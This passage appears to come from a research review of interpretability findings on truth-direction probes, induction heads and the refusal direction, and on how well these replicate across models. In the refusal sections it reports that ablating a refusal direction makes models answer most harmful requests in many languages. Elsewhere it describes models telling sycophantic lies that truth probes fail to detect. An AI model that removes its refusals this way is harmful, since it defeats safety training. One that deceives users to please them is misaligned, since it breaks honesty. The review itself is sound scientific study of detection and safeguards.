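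Before intervening, Marks and Tegmark looked for where the model might represent whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a false statement that Chicago is in Canada and copied in activations from a run where the city was Toronto, one token and one layer at a time. Apart from the activations over the city's name and those just before the answer, the activations over the statement's last word and period affected the answer most. They therefore trained their probes there and intervened in the same place.

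The intervention used prompts with two labeled Spanish translations and a third for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. For each set of statements, let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Adding the probe's direction to the activations for false statements should raise D. The normalized indirect effect measures how far it rises:

NIE = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labeled true ones. A matching formula measures the reverse change, from true to false.

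For example, suppose that D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. In LLaMA-2-13B, a logistic regression probe trained on cities had an NIE of 0.13. With these invented values of D, the probe would raise D for false statements to −0.6 + 0.13 × 1.2, or about −0.44, and the model would still favor FALSE. The difference-in-means probe trained on the same city statements had an NIE of 0.77, which would raise D to about 0.32, and the model would favor TRUE. The two probes classified the translations about equally well, so accuracy alone did not reveal the difference in NIE.

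The gap can arise because logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates two groups, which may differ from the direction that leads from one group to the other. In an invented example, being true adds (2,0) to a statement's activations, and an unrelated feature adds (1,1) to half of the statements. False statements then lie at (0,0) and (1,1), and true ones at (2,0) and (3,1). The difference in means is (2,0), which is the effect of truth. Logistic regression tends toward (1,−1), because this direction cancels the unrelated feature and leaves the widest margin between the groups. Both directions separate the statements perfectly, but adding (2,0) to the false statement at (0,0) gives the activations of a true statement, while adding (1,−1) gives a point unlike any of the four.

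### The control that worked too well

The difference-in-means direction from the probable-text control also had large effects. The table gives the NIE for the difference-in-means direction from each training set, always measured on affirmative Spanish translations.

| Training texts | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
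| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" statements | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" statements | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The control was better at making the models classify false statements as true than one of the four truth directions in the 13B model and three of the four in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark called it a surprisingly good baseline. They did not establish why it worked, but suggested that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the translations might be responsible.

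If so, the false-to-true results are weak evidence that the models use a representation of truth in particular. The true-to-false results are stronger, at least for the 70B model, where every truth direction scored 0.89 or more and the control scored 0.27. A good next experiment would be to repeat the intervention on negated translations. A truth direction should still push false statements toward TRUE, but there is no reason to expect this from a direction for probable text.

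### Two directions

These experiments left it unclear why training on affirmative statements fails for negated ones. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τG + τpP.

Here μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones, much like association in the Paris example.

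A little algebra shows what happens to a probe. For affirmative statements, the difference in means is 2(G + P). A true negated statement lies at G − P from its average, so its score along G + P is

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If direction G is longer than direction P, the score is positive and the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, the probe gives true and false negated statements the same score, so it does no better than chance. If P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones.

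Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels P and leaves 2G. In Levinstein and Herrmann's test, only 3% of the statements were negated, so the difference in means is proportional to G + 0.93P. Their classifier was not linear, so this calculation is only a guide, but it suggests why adding a few negations helped so little.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in LLaMA-3-8B from five topics at a time and tested them on the sixth. G ranked true statements above false ones almost perfectly for both kinds of statement. P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. G also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or" and on German translations, neither of which was in the training data. The improvement came mostly from better training data, since ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement was 95%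 accurate on new topics, compared with 94% for the researchers' own method based on G.

When the researchers removed both G and P from the activations for city statements, a new probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones, but it failed on other topics. Each topic evidently has its own features that correlate with truth, which is a good reason to train probes on several topics. The researchers claimed only that truth takes up at least two dimensions, and said they had not tested the effects of intervening on them.

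### The reversal depends on the layer

That study examined one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated city statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, these probes worked on both kinds of statement.

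The amount of truth-related variation in activations that each direction explained matches this pattern. At layer 7, P explained about 38% and G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, G explained more than P, and P's share was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model more than a fixed property of truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same transition in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements in the cities and negated cities datasets were opposite in early layers, at right angles later, and finally the same.

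The probes did very well on new affirmative statements at both layer 7 and layer 16, so testing only those statements would have given no reason to prefer layer 16.

Depth doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, well past the point where the reversal ends in Llama-3.1-8B, and still found accuracy below chance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that such failures depend more on the model than on the type of probe. It trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found strong generalization to simple logical changes like negation and weaker generalization to harder question sets. But it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe that scores barely above 0.5 is of little use.

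Changes that don't affect a statement's logic can also make truth classifiers perform worse. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on altered versions of the original statements, using the layer that had worked best on the originals. It concluded that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

### Instructions and reasoning steps

Most studies show the model only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried adding instructions, with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with instructions were almost perpendicular to those found without them, and probes trained without instructions sometimes failed on activations from prompts that included them.

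The instructions also improved some kinds of transfer. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, worked poorly on facts about cities when the model had no instructions, but its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 with them. The researchers checked whether any extra text would have this effect. Prompts that opened with meaningless text or "Read the following sentence" and ended with "Answer:" did not. Asking the question without "Answer:" produced directions close to those found without instructions.

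So the effect seems to require both a question about correctness and a point at which the model is about to reply. Another possible explanation, then, is that the probe detects the answer the model is about to give rather than its judgment of the truth. That answer would be much the same for arithmetic as for cities. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between a model's recognition of harm and its decision to refuse. The distinction is crucial for detecting lies, because a lying model's reply would differ from its judgment of the truth.

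Probes had trouble with statements that take several steps to check, with or without instructions. They did well on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check as two separate facts. With five cities in the list, the AUROC fell to about 0.82 even for a probe trained on lists of that length, and to 0.57 for a probe trained on two cities. Most of the drop came at three cities, when the model had to count. Arithmetic showed a similar decline after one operation.

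These may not be failures of the probes. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could answer the questions, and if a model miscounts, it has no correct judgment for a probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, which could also have affected the results. The results still show that a probe's success on one-step facts doesn't reliably predict its success on statements that need computation, which include many of the claims people would most want to check.

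### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) changed the subject matter much more in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using statements about definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, linear probes trained on any one of these kinds transferred well to the others. A fictional statement such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is not literally true, so a probe that classifies it as true must track something closer to "correct in this context".

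Some of this transfer may come from probes detecting the word "not" rather than truth. For every kind of statement except ethics, a language model wrote true claims and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by inserting "not". The word is therefore more common in the false statements, and a probe could use it in all four sets. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the false claims changed a name or a number instead, but including true statements containing "not" would have made the test harder.

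The probes failed on two kinds of lying. To collect examples of sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and math questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie when the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert. In the honest cases, the expert preferred the model's first answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC near 0.55 on these examples. The result was much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the model's mistakes don't explain the low score.

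In the other kind, expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. On these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for honesty in context near 1. The actual score was again near 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of data fails to find it. That may be so, but a joint probe can always combine separate features if it has seen examples of each. Suppose that factual truth changes only the first of two activations and honesty toward an expert changes only the second. A probe along (1,1) would detect both, although the two have nothing in common. Ying and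 colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be mixtures of specific ones. The failure of probes that had never seen sycophantic lies is therefore more relevant to detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies.

They hypothesize that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for every kind of statement to ones that work for only one. They found examples along this range by repeatedly removing directions from the activations and training new probes on what remained. Finding one truth direction doesn't rule out others, as with the cones of refusal directions.

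Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to change how it represents truth. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 8B and 70B, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The change also appeared in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers constrained their probes more tightly.

### Similar directions and similar scores

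Ying's team also tested a common way to compare truth directions. Ordinary cosine similarity was close to 0 for many pairs of probes, including the ones for definitions and facts about the world, yet the definition probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on those facts. The reason is that the activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ almost everywhere and still agree on the dimensions that matter. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how the test data vary:

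cos_Σ(a, b) = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. If one probe is nearly perfect on some kind of statement and another gives those statements similar scores, the second must do well too. The formula also can't be used to predict transfer to an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

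It does show that a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two truth directions are unrelated. This weakens the case that the nearly perpendicular directions Poulis and colleagues found with and without instructions are unrelated, although their transfer tests also suggest that they are. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same problem. It compared directions for "is true" and "is false" across 16 models and found cosine similarities less negative than −1, the value for exact opposites. The researchers concluded that models don't encode true and false as two ends of one line. That may be right, but dimensions that hardly vary could account for part of the difference from −1.

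### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues ran their intervention on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how much more likely the model was to give the correct answer than a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added either a direction specific to one kind of data or the general one.

On average, the specific directions raised the difference in log probability by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and lowered it by about 7%, respectively. Both effects were small, and they were largest where the model already favored the correct answer. Steering made the model slightly more confident in correct answers it already favored, but rarely changed which answer it favored.

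The test also favored directions for factual truth, since every question asked for a fact. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A fairer comparison would steer the model on questions that pressure it to agree with someone. For now, a direction that detects falsehood across many kinds of data may not be one the model uses to choose its answers.

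### Which claims the evidence supports

Strong evidence shows that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements in a form that a linear probe can detect. A probe trained at a suitable layer, on data that include negations, works on new topics and on both affirmative and negated statements. Neither association nor the probability of the text can explain this result. However, the experiments don't distinguish truth from common belief, because researchers chose statements on which the two agree.

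The best truth direction changes with the layer, the instructions and the kind of statement, so the evidence does not support the claim that a model has one truth direction for all purposes. A joint probe that covers all of these cases may be a mixture of several directions. There is some causal evidence, mainly for short factual statements in LLaMA-2, but part of it is ambiguous because the probable-text control also had a strong effect.

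These results also don't show that a probe can tell when a model is lying. A lie is a mismatch between what a model says and what it represents as true, and most of these probes were trained on statements that an experimenter wrote. Lie detectors built on such probes have to be tested on lies that models tell without being instructed to. The sycophancy results show that a detector can classify factual statements very well and still miss such lies.

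## Repeat the findings on other models and in other hands

Truth directions behaved differently in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and in the base and chat versions of the same model, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another. Researchers can repeat a finding in three ways, and each can expose different errors.

- **Rerunning the same code on the same model** can expose bugs, mislabeled data and steps that the paper left out. It can't expose a flaw in the method, because the rerun has the same flaw.
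- **Repeating the method on a new model** shows whether the effect depends on one model's design or training. A failure is ambiguous, though, since a setting that suited the old model may not suit the new one.
- **Testing the same claim by a new method** can show that the old method produced the effect. If the answers differ, the two methods may simply measure different things, as few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference do.

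It also helps if other people do the work, because a group that repeats its own experiment tends to repeat its unwritten choices.

### One reproduction in detail

A reproduction of a different interpretability paper shows how much the first two approaches can find. Ortu and colleagues had studied what determines whether a model recalls a fact from its training or copies a false statement from its prompt. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continues with "Apple" if it recalls the fact and "Google" if it copies. They traced the outcome to a few attention heads, which mostly strengthen or weaken the copying.

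Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reran the experiments on two of the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They had to gather code from several branches of a repository and fix errors in it. Ortu and colleagues had reported keeping only prompts for which the model knew the fact, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the fact was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 for Pythia. They filtered the prompts again, and the main results held in both models.

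The results carried over less well to Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. In Llama, similar interventions on the most influential heads raised it only from 15% to 22%. The behavior may depend on more heads in Llama, or the method for finding the heads may work less well there. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell which.

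New prompts revealed further limits. When the second sentence was a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the factual answer about half the time without any intervention. Evidently, much of the original copying occurred because the prompts repeated a sentence word for word. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In all but three subject areas, GPT-2 small still mostly gave the false answer after the intervention. The original paper's findings hold for its own models and prompts, but its list of important heads is a poor guide to other subjects.

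### Induction heads in newer models

The random-token test for induction heads is easy to repeat. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) ran it on eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The top head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a head that attends at random.

Evidence that these heads affect predictions was less consistent across models. Saldaña Ulloa removed the top head from each model, measured how much worse the model became at a copying task, and compared this with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. The top head clearly mattered more in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but in the GPT-2 family its effect was weak or hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-2 may still use induction heads, since others can take over from the one removed.

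In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by removing all the induction heads at once. They also made the task harder by repeating blocks such as "b c a" and "c b a" in random order, so that the token after "c" depended on the block. A head that copied whatever had followed "c" before would often be wrong.

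Intact Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict these sequences. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest stayed above chance but lost much of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Saanum and colleagues reproduced their results in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 0.6B.

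They also found induction heads in later layers that learned which earlier occurrence to use. When they removed a previous-token head from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the tokens from the right kind of block. The two-head mechanism therefore handles more than literal copying in these models. But the sequences consisted entirely of repeated material, so the results are not new evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning.

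### The refusal direction in other languages

Arditi and colleagues extracted and tested the refusal direction with requests in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the same kinds of requests into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Removing a direction computed from English requests greatly reduced refusals in every language where the models normally refuse. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, with the models answering roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests.

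Yoruba was the exception. The three models in the main comparison already answered between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention. It was also the only language in the set with clearly limited data and tools for language technology, so the exception might apply to Yoruba alone or to other languages with similarly limited resources.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, adapted the released code and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model was Qwen2.5-14B, which the first study had also used. It normally answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English. When a model already answers nearly everything, an ablation can't raise that share by much. Ivanova therefore calculated what fraction of the remaining refusals an ablation eliminated:

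Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where c is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A value of 1 means that no refusals remain, and 0 means no change. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered the share of Bashkir requests answered from 0.88 to 0.72, which gives a Δ of about −1.3.

The Belarusian direction transferred well, except to Bashkir. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 25% to 72%, so Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik are not effective on any language is too strong for Tajik.

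Part of the failure may come from the extraction. When a model answers about nine in ten harmful requests in a language, there are few refusals from which to compute a refusal direction. But extraction can't explain all of the failure, because adding the English direction also worked less well in Bashkir and Tajik. It lowered the share of requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, compared with a drop from 24% to 1% in Belarusian.

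Ivanova belongs to the research group at LMU Munich that released the original code, so this repeat is only partly independent. It still found a limit that the first study missed because of its choice of languages.

The direction also gave a weak signal in one newer model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) computed new refusal directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They then measured the cosine similarity between each model's direction and its activations for questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for questions the model usually refused and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen3, refused questions also scored higher than harmless prompts, but all the values were near zero.

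Epifantsev and colleagues call the Qwen3 result only suggestive. Qwen3 rarely refused these questions, which left just 67 refusals to analyze, and the researchers read activations at a different token in each model. The weak signal is therefore poor evidence for or against a refusal direction in Qwen3.

### Truth directions by another method

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) changed both the models and the method. It covers 14 open models from six families, all with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. It uses pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted the activations for one statement from those for the other, then found the direction these differences most shared. The two statements in a pair must differ in truth, but the method uses information about which one is true only to decide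 which end of the direction means "true".

On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a public collection of facts and false alternatives, a single direction had an AUROC between 0.616 and 0.876, depending on the model. The lower scores are partly due to facts the models had not learned, since they correctly completed only 26% to 42% of a sample of these facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.792 on CounterFact but 0.938 on 45 well-known facts.

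The best-known failure of truth probes, that they don't generalize from affirmative to negated statements, also reappeared. In the same model, a direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. This is stronger evidence than rerunning the original code would provide, because a flaw in one type of probe can't explain it.

The new method's results also depended on whether each statement ended with a period. Vicidomini included the period and read activations there. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, so the difference between two statements includes the difference between two words. Leaving out the period reduced an ordinary probe's average advantage over the single direction from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models, which made truth look almost one-dimensional. Someone trying to reproduce such a result without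 knowing about the period could easily reach a different conclusion.

| Finding | Models in the first studies | Later model families | Who repeated it | What failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Models with one or two layers, then 34 Anthropic models with up to 13 billion parameters | GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama 2 and 3, InternLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, SmolLM3 | Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt, Saanum and colleagues, Saldaña Ulloa | The claim that they account for most few-shot learning, and a clear effect from removing one head in GPT-2 |
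| Refusal direction | 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and 3.1, Qwen3 | Wollschläger and colleagues, Joad and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, Epifantsev and colleagues | One direction for every kind of refusal, reliable directions from Bashkir and Tajik, and a clear signal in Qwen3 8B |
| Truth directions | LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters | Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Phi-2, Granite, TinyLlama | Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues, Ying and colleagues, Vicidomini | Transfer from affirmative to negated statements, and from factual statements to sycophantic lies |

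### Why 14 models are not 14 tests

The number of models in a study can exaggerate the evidence, because models often share training data, designs and even weights. Suppose that the results from any two models have a correlation of ρ. An average over n models is then about as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 14 models and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 14 / 7.5, or about 1.9.

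Vicidomini provides some evidence on how much model families matter. Vicidomini computed separate truth directions for 33 kinds of fact, such as citizenship or a product's manufacturer, measured how similar each was to the others, and compared these patterns across models. After a correction for noise, agreement averaged 0.861 within families and 0.786 between them. Agreement between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B was 0.983, so testing both adds very little to testing one.

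One explanation for the agreement between families is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models in the study had teachers. Vicidomini predicted that models without teachers would agree less with the rest, but two of them, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, agreed more than the Llama and Gemma models did. This is evidence against distillation as the cause, but similar training text could still explain the agreement. The study also tested all 14 models on the same questions, which could create some agreement.

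Agreement among models that were all trained on web text helps predict what the next model will do, if it also learns from web text. That agreement is much weaker evidence that the effect follows from the transformer design or from language itself.

### What it means for a claim to extend

Two models that are said to "have the same mechanism" may share only part of it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five axes along which a claim about one model might extend to another. The table gives examples of how these axes apply to the three findings.

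| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A component does the same job | Heads that pass the random-token test appear in many model families |
| Position | The component is in a similar place | The best layer for Vicidomini's truth direction ranged from just over a third to just under two-thirds of the way through the model |
| Development | The component forms at a similar point in training | Induction heads form at a predictable time if batch and context size are known |
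| Relation | The component works with others in the same way | An induction head relies on an earlier previous-token head, although GPT-2 shows signs of a variant |
| Configuration | The component has a similar geometry in the weights or activations | Truth directions for different kinds of fact have similar arrangements across models |

Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two components the same. A match on any other axis is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

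Trott tested the position and development of previous-token heads, the first half of the induction mechanism, in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine models that differed only in their random starting point, or seed. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on ten English stories and measured each head's attention to the token just before the current one.

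The timing of the heads' formation was more consistent across models than their position. They typically emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position varied even when only the seed differed. In the smallest models, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. We therefore shouldn't expect a claim about a particular head, such as "layer 3, head 1", to hold in other models.

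The correlations are less impressive than they sound, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The Pythia models were also trained on the same data with the same number of tokens per step. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch and context size largely determine when induction heads form, so close agreement on timing within Pythia is little evidence about models with other training settings. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that generalization should work at least there. The test also measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

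### What made repetition cheap

All the models in these repeats have open weights, so anyone can download them and read or change their activations. The Pythia developers also released 154 snapshots of each model's training, and other researchers later released the extra seeds that Trott used. TransformerLens, a shared software library, let Dotsinski and colleagues inspect individual heads in three models without writing new tools for each. Ivanova could start from working code and focus on new languages.

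The experiments are small. Wang and colleagues computed each refusal direction from only 256 requests, and the test for induction heads needs no dataset.

These savings made modest hardware sufficient. Trott ran the 36 Pythia models on a 2022 Mac laptop. Saldaña Ulloa used one RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card, and Ivanova used one A100, a data-center chip. Dotsinski and colleagues used a single H100, a more powerful data-center chip, for 57 hours to produce their final results and another 40.5 hours for tests and failed runs. These figures leave out the labor of repairing the code and data, which may be the larger expense when the computation is this short.

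### Did cheap repetition make the findings more reliable?

When an experiment takes little compute to repeat, researchers can find the limits of an effect sooner. The claim that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages appeared in May 2025. By October 2026, one researcher using one chip had found that the directions extracted from some languages were much less effective. Repeats can also fail outright, as some did for claims that models can report on their own internal states.

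However, easy repeats tend to test the same few things. Vicidomini used only small models because the calculations needed high numerical precision, which made larger models too computationally demanding. Studies that share a dataset can also share its faults. *Competition of Mechanisms* took its prompts from CounterFact, which Vicidomini also used, and Vicidomini's categories include product manufacturers. Some of the true statements about manufacturers may therefore repeat a company name that is already in the product's name, so a truth direction could pick up on the repeated name instead of truth. Repeats on CounterFact could all agree and still share this problem.

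Easy experiments also attract more researchers, so more papers mention the findings. This can make an easily tested finding look better established than an expensive result that nobody has tried to repeat, even if the expensive result is just as sound.

Induction heads, the refusal direction and truth directions can't show how much being easy to repeat contributed to a finding's reliability, because all three are findings that held up. A fair comparison would pick demonstrations when they were new, some easy to repeat and some hard, then follow all of them. These cases do support the narrower conclusion that easy replication revealed errors and limits the original groups had missed.

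### Closed frontier models

Much less is known about closed frontier models, the most capable systems whose developers keep the weights private. Measuring an induction score or removing a direction requires access to a model's activations, and outsiders normally see only a closed model's answers. Olsson and colleagues could study a 13-billion-parameter Anthropic model because they worked at the company, but outside researchers could not repeat the test on it.

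None of these repeats used a closed frontier model, and the largest models in the refusal and truth studies had 70 or 72 billion parameters. Trott points out that developers choose which models to release for their own research or commercial reasons, so the available models are not a representative sample.

Extrapolating from model size is also risky. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, yet Dotsinski and colleagues found its heads much less specialized. Differences in training or design can evidently matter even between models of similar size. Developers of closed models could reduce this uncertainty without releasing weights by running the published tests themselves and reporting both scores and failures.

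## Test for usefulness: what the findings made possible

The last of the six checks is to try to use the finding, and there are three main ways to do so. Researchers can build further studies on it. Anyone who works with a model can use it to predict or explain what the model does. A developer can build it into a deployed system, where it has to compete with simpler methods, including reading the model's output.

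Induction heads have been useful to researchers as a test case for methods such as causal scrubbing, because their workings were already largely known and researchers knew roughly what to expect. They also explain some strange model behavior, such as wrongly predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs". Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, cite work that traces another failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, to overly dominant induction heads. In their own study, they asked whether induction heads could also help developers train better models.

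### Copying exercises during training

If induction heads drive learning from examples, extra training on copying might make a model better at it. Sabry and Belz tested this by inserting short copying exercises into ordinary training text. In the first version, each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third used one of the two orders at random each time.

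Before each natural text, the training program inserted an exercise with probability

m(t) = 0.5 × (1 − t / T),

where t is the number of natural tokens so far and T is the number planned for the whole run. The probability falls steadily from 50% to zero and averages 25%, or about one exercise for every four natural texts. Most of the practice comes early because Sabry and Belz wanted to trigger the formation of induction heads without disturbing the later stages of training.

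The researchers trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. At each size, one model was trained only on natural text. All versions took the same number of training steps, so the exercises could improve a model only if they were more useful than the natural text they replaced.

On 14 standard benchmarks with a few examples in the prompt, the exercises made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, the best version with exercises averaged 24.3 and the natural-text version averaged 24.2. Sabry and Belz also used 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or giving the next item in a sequence, with ten examples each. Models at the two smaller sizes did about equally well with and without exercises, but at 1 billion parameters the natural-text model was clearly the best.

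The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, rose from 21.8 to at least 25.8 in the smallest models and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. The loss therefore rose by about 0.17 and 0.06 nats, respectively.

Induction activity increased in the two smaller model sizes. Strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier, and slightly more heads had a positive copying score (five instead of three, and eight instead of seven). But at 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 such heads and the best version with exercises had six. Sabry and Belz's summary that the exercises "reliably" increase induction activity is therefore too strong for their largest model. Reverse-copying exercises produced almost no reverse-copying heads at any size.

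### A visible mechanism and one the model depends on

Sabry and Belz explain their result by distinguishing visible mechanisms, which a measurement such as the induction score detects, from load-bearing ones, without which the model's behavior gets worse. The exercises might create several heads that can all do the same copying job. Each would then be easy to detect, but the others could replace it if it were removed.

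To test this, they removed the highest-scoring induction heads from each layer and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks, with the result for induction heads first in each cell and the result for random heads second.

| Training text | 130 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
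| With forward copying | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reverse copying | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every size, removing the induction heads reduced the natural-text model's performance the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that models depend more on the induction heads that natural text produces, and that the exercises produce redundant ones.

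The results of removing random heads make this less convincing. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its accuracy by 17%, so the noise in these figures is large. At 500 million parameters, subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order, and the model trained on forward copying lost more (14.1 points) than the natural-text model (10.4 points). At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model still lost the most.

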